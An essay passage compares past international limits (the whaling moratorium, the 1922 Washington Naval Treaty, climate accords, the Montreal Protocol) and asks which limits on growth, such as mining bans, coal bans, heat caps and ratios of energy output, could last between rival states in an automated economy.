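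Letting states inspect their own whaling fleets did not prevent cheating. After 1948, Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales that they never reported, even though Soviet inspectors sailed with them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Norway objected and resumed whaling in 1993, Iceland followed in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters. Even so, commercial whalers now kill around a thousand whales a year, compared with tens of thousands in the 1960s. Most countries had little reason to cheat, because vegetable and mineral oils had replaced whale oil.

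The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for limiting a contest between great powers. It fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. To reassure Japan, the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. The navies scrapped dozens of ships and stopped building battleships for years, but put some of the savings into cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Japan's leaders came to resent the ratio. In December 1934 they gave notice that Japan would withdraw, and the limits stopped applying to it two years later. In 1937 Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

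Almost every country has joined international climate agreements, but the agreements have had limited effect. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was missing its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since governments signed the first climate convention in 1992. They would probably have risen further without any agreement, though cheap solar panels have arguably slowed them more than any treaty clause has.

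| Agreement | Stakes at signing | States that mattered most | Substitute for what it limited | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | Almost none | About two dozen | Mines elsewhere | Any leading member, on site |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Moderate | A few producers | Other chemicals | Independent air monitors |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Low for most | A handful of whaling nations | Other oils and meat | Mostly the whalers' governments |
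| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | High | Five | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft | Naval attachés and spies |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | High | Dozens | Clean energy, cheap only recently | National reports and satellites |

The agreements that lasted asked states to give up little or offered them a substitute that was nearly as good. The Washington treaty didn't last, even though it had only five parties and covered ships that were hard to hide. Navies could continue the same contest by building cruisers instead, whereas the new refrigerant used under the Montreal Protocol met the need for cooling without harming the ozone layer. These five cases differ in too many ways to prove which condition matters most, but low stakes and harmless substitutes look more important than the number of parties.

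### Which limits could last in an automated economy

Some of these conditions would hold. Two or three great powers and the makers of advanced chips could decide most of the outcome, and mines, power stations and heat are easy to detect. The stakes are low today because nobody has an automated economy or could profitably build on the open ocean, but they will rise once a state can see what such places would be worth to it.

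Agreements on protected areas therefore have the best chance of holding, particularly if states make them early. A state that can't build in Antarctica or over a coral reef can usually build somewhere else. A complete ban is also easier to keep than a partial one. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that enemies need "focal points" to limit a war, meaning obvious lines that each expects the other to respect. He writes about conflict between humans and AI systems, but the idea applies here too. Any mine in Antarctica would clearly break a ban on mining there, but if states were allowed to build over a third of a reef, they could argue for years about whether someone had built over 35%.

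A ban on large new coal-fired industry might also hold if solar power and reactors became cheap enough to replace coal. While coal still let an economy double faster, a frightened state would be tempted to break the ban. A cap on total heat would be harder still, because it would eventually limit growth itself. States might accept a cap once they could move industry into space, but they would then need an agreement about space.

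Rivals that agreed to slow growth overall would have no harmless substitute for it, so their agreement would need to deal directly with the fear of falling behind. They could follow the Washington treaty's use of a ratio and cap how far each may pull ahead of the other, for example by promising to keep their energy output within 20% of each other's. A poorer state might reject a rule that kept it behind, as Japan did, unless the ratio moved towards equality or the state received compensation.

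A slower agreed pace would also be easier to enforce. Suppose both states promise to double no more than once every two years, one secretly doubles every year, and inspectors need six months to prove it. By then the cheater is 19% larger than its rival, and the rival can still respond. If the limit were one doubling every two months and the cheater doubled every month, it would be eight times as large as its rival after the same six months.
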